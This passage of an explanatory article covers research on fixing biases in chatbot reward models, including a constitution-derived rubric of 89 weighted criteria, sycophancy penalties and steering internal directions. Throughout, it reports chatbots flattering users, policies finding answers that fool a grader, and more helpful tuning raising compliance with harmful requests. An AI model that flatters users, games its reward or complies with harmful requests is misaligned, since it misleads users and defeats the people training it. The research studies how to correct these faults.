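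The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases. Five reduced true quality in at least one setting, counting results from the new tests of the methods by Fein and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. Twelve others improved the policy's answers, but too few other features were measured to rule out a side effect. For the remaining 13, the quality of a policy's answers was not measured.

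The recommended check is practical to run. A developer would use best-of-N sampling or a short training run, starting from at least two different models. They would then report changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, and the spread of scores before and after. The check can still miss side effects on features that nobody measured.

### Replacing the score with written criteria

Written criteria let people see and change what a reward favours without searching for directions in a network. SARM's weights are also visible, but someone has to work out what its features mean. Sodhi and colleagues translated reward models into rubrics with ARGO, but left open whether editing a rubric would improve a policy. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Constitutions to Control*, using a rubric based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a published document that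 sets out how the chatbot should behave.

Claude Opus 4.7 converted the constitution into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The experiments used 89 of them, mainly those on which the test answers differed. A language model grades an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades:

r = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₈₉g₈₉

To set the weights, the researchers gave a language model the whole constitution and had it rank several answers to each prompt. They then used an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the weights that best predicted the rankings. They did this separately for Gemma 3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b, and each model did its own grading and ranking.

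The sycophancy grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer and judges how far the original answer had moved from it towards what the user wanted to hear. This avoids penalising praise that the model would have given anyway.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so the reward favoured it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for gpt-oss-20b. Telling a judge to follow good principles therefore did not guarantee that the reward would match them. In an ordinary reward model, this fault would have been hidden among billions of parameters, but here anyone could see it in a list of 89 weights.

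Gaebler and colleagues corrected the weight in two ways. They refitted the reward under the constraint that desirable behaviours could not have negative weights, nor undesirable ones positive weights. This rules out a reward for sycophancy but allows a weight of zero. They also added explicit penalties of increasing strength to both the original reward and the constrained one, with similar results.

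The researchers then trained three chatbots to imitate feedback chosen with the corrected reward. For each of about 1,000 poems and mathematical solutions, they used the reward to choose one piece of feedback from candidates with ratings from 1 to 5. After training, each chatbot rated new texts twice, once when the user claimed to like the text and once when the user claimed to dislike it. The gap between the two ratings shrank in all three chatbots as the penalty increased. It also shrank for written arguments, which were not in the training data. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader sometimes missed sycophancy. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following did not consistently decline as the penalty grew.

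This is stronger evidence than rescoring, because the chatbots wrote new answers after training. But they learned from a fixed set of candidate answers rather than through reinforcement learning, where a policy can discover answers that fool the grader. The researchers leave open whether the correction would still work with reinforcement learning.

### What a rubric cannot learn

A rubric also limits which biases a reward can pick up from its labels. Gaebler and colleagues had chatbots recommend one of two jobs to people with male or female names, and altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice. Policies trained with ordinary reward models became more biased as that share grew, and the bias spread to film recommendations. Policies trained with the rubric hardly changed. The rubric's discrimination criterion measures whether an answer depends on a person's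 gender but not which gender benefits, so no weight on it can directly reward the stereotype.

The reward also cannot directly favour a good quality that has no criterion, even if the labels clearly favour it. An unwanted behaviour without a criterion cannot be corrected directly either, and training may push the policy towards it. For example, a rubric drawn from a constitution would be unlikely to have a criterion about goblins.

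The criteria are also not fully independent. When the researchers increased the weight on helpfulness, the chatbots became more helpful but also complied more with harmful requests, and some gave more liberal answers to political questions. The researchers did not report how confidence or length changed after the sycophancy penalty, so the result does not rule out a side effect like the one found with the length penalty.

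### Adjusting the chatbot instead

Developers could also change features in the chatbot instead of the reward model. Fein and colleagues cite studies in which researchers steer a chatbot by adding a concept's direction to its internal state while it writes. They also cite a 2025 method by Casademunt and colleagues that removes unwanted directions, found with sparse autoencoders, during fine-tuning.

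This approach acts on the behaviour itself, so its effect is easy to measure. It can also address faults that a reward model did not cause, such as the sycophancy that Claude 2 already had before reinforcement learning. It may also be more precise. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a direction in a chatbot's middle layers that changed agreement with false claims and left agreement with true ones almost untouched. The final states of reward models did not show this separation, but reward models are built from language models, so their middle layers may contain it. Fein and colleagues removed directions only from the final state, and removing one from an earlier layer might correct sycophancy better.

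The main weakness of adjusting only the chatbot is that the faulty reward remains. The next policy trained on it can learn to flatter again, and blocking one direction during training still leaves a reward for flattering in other ways. Correcting the reward model also improves everything else that uses its scores, including best-of-N sampling and the filtering of training data. Both approaches require developers to identify the fault first, and they can be combined, as OpenAI did to deal with the goblin habit.
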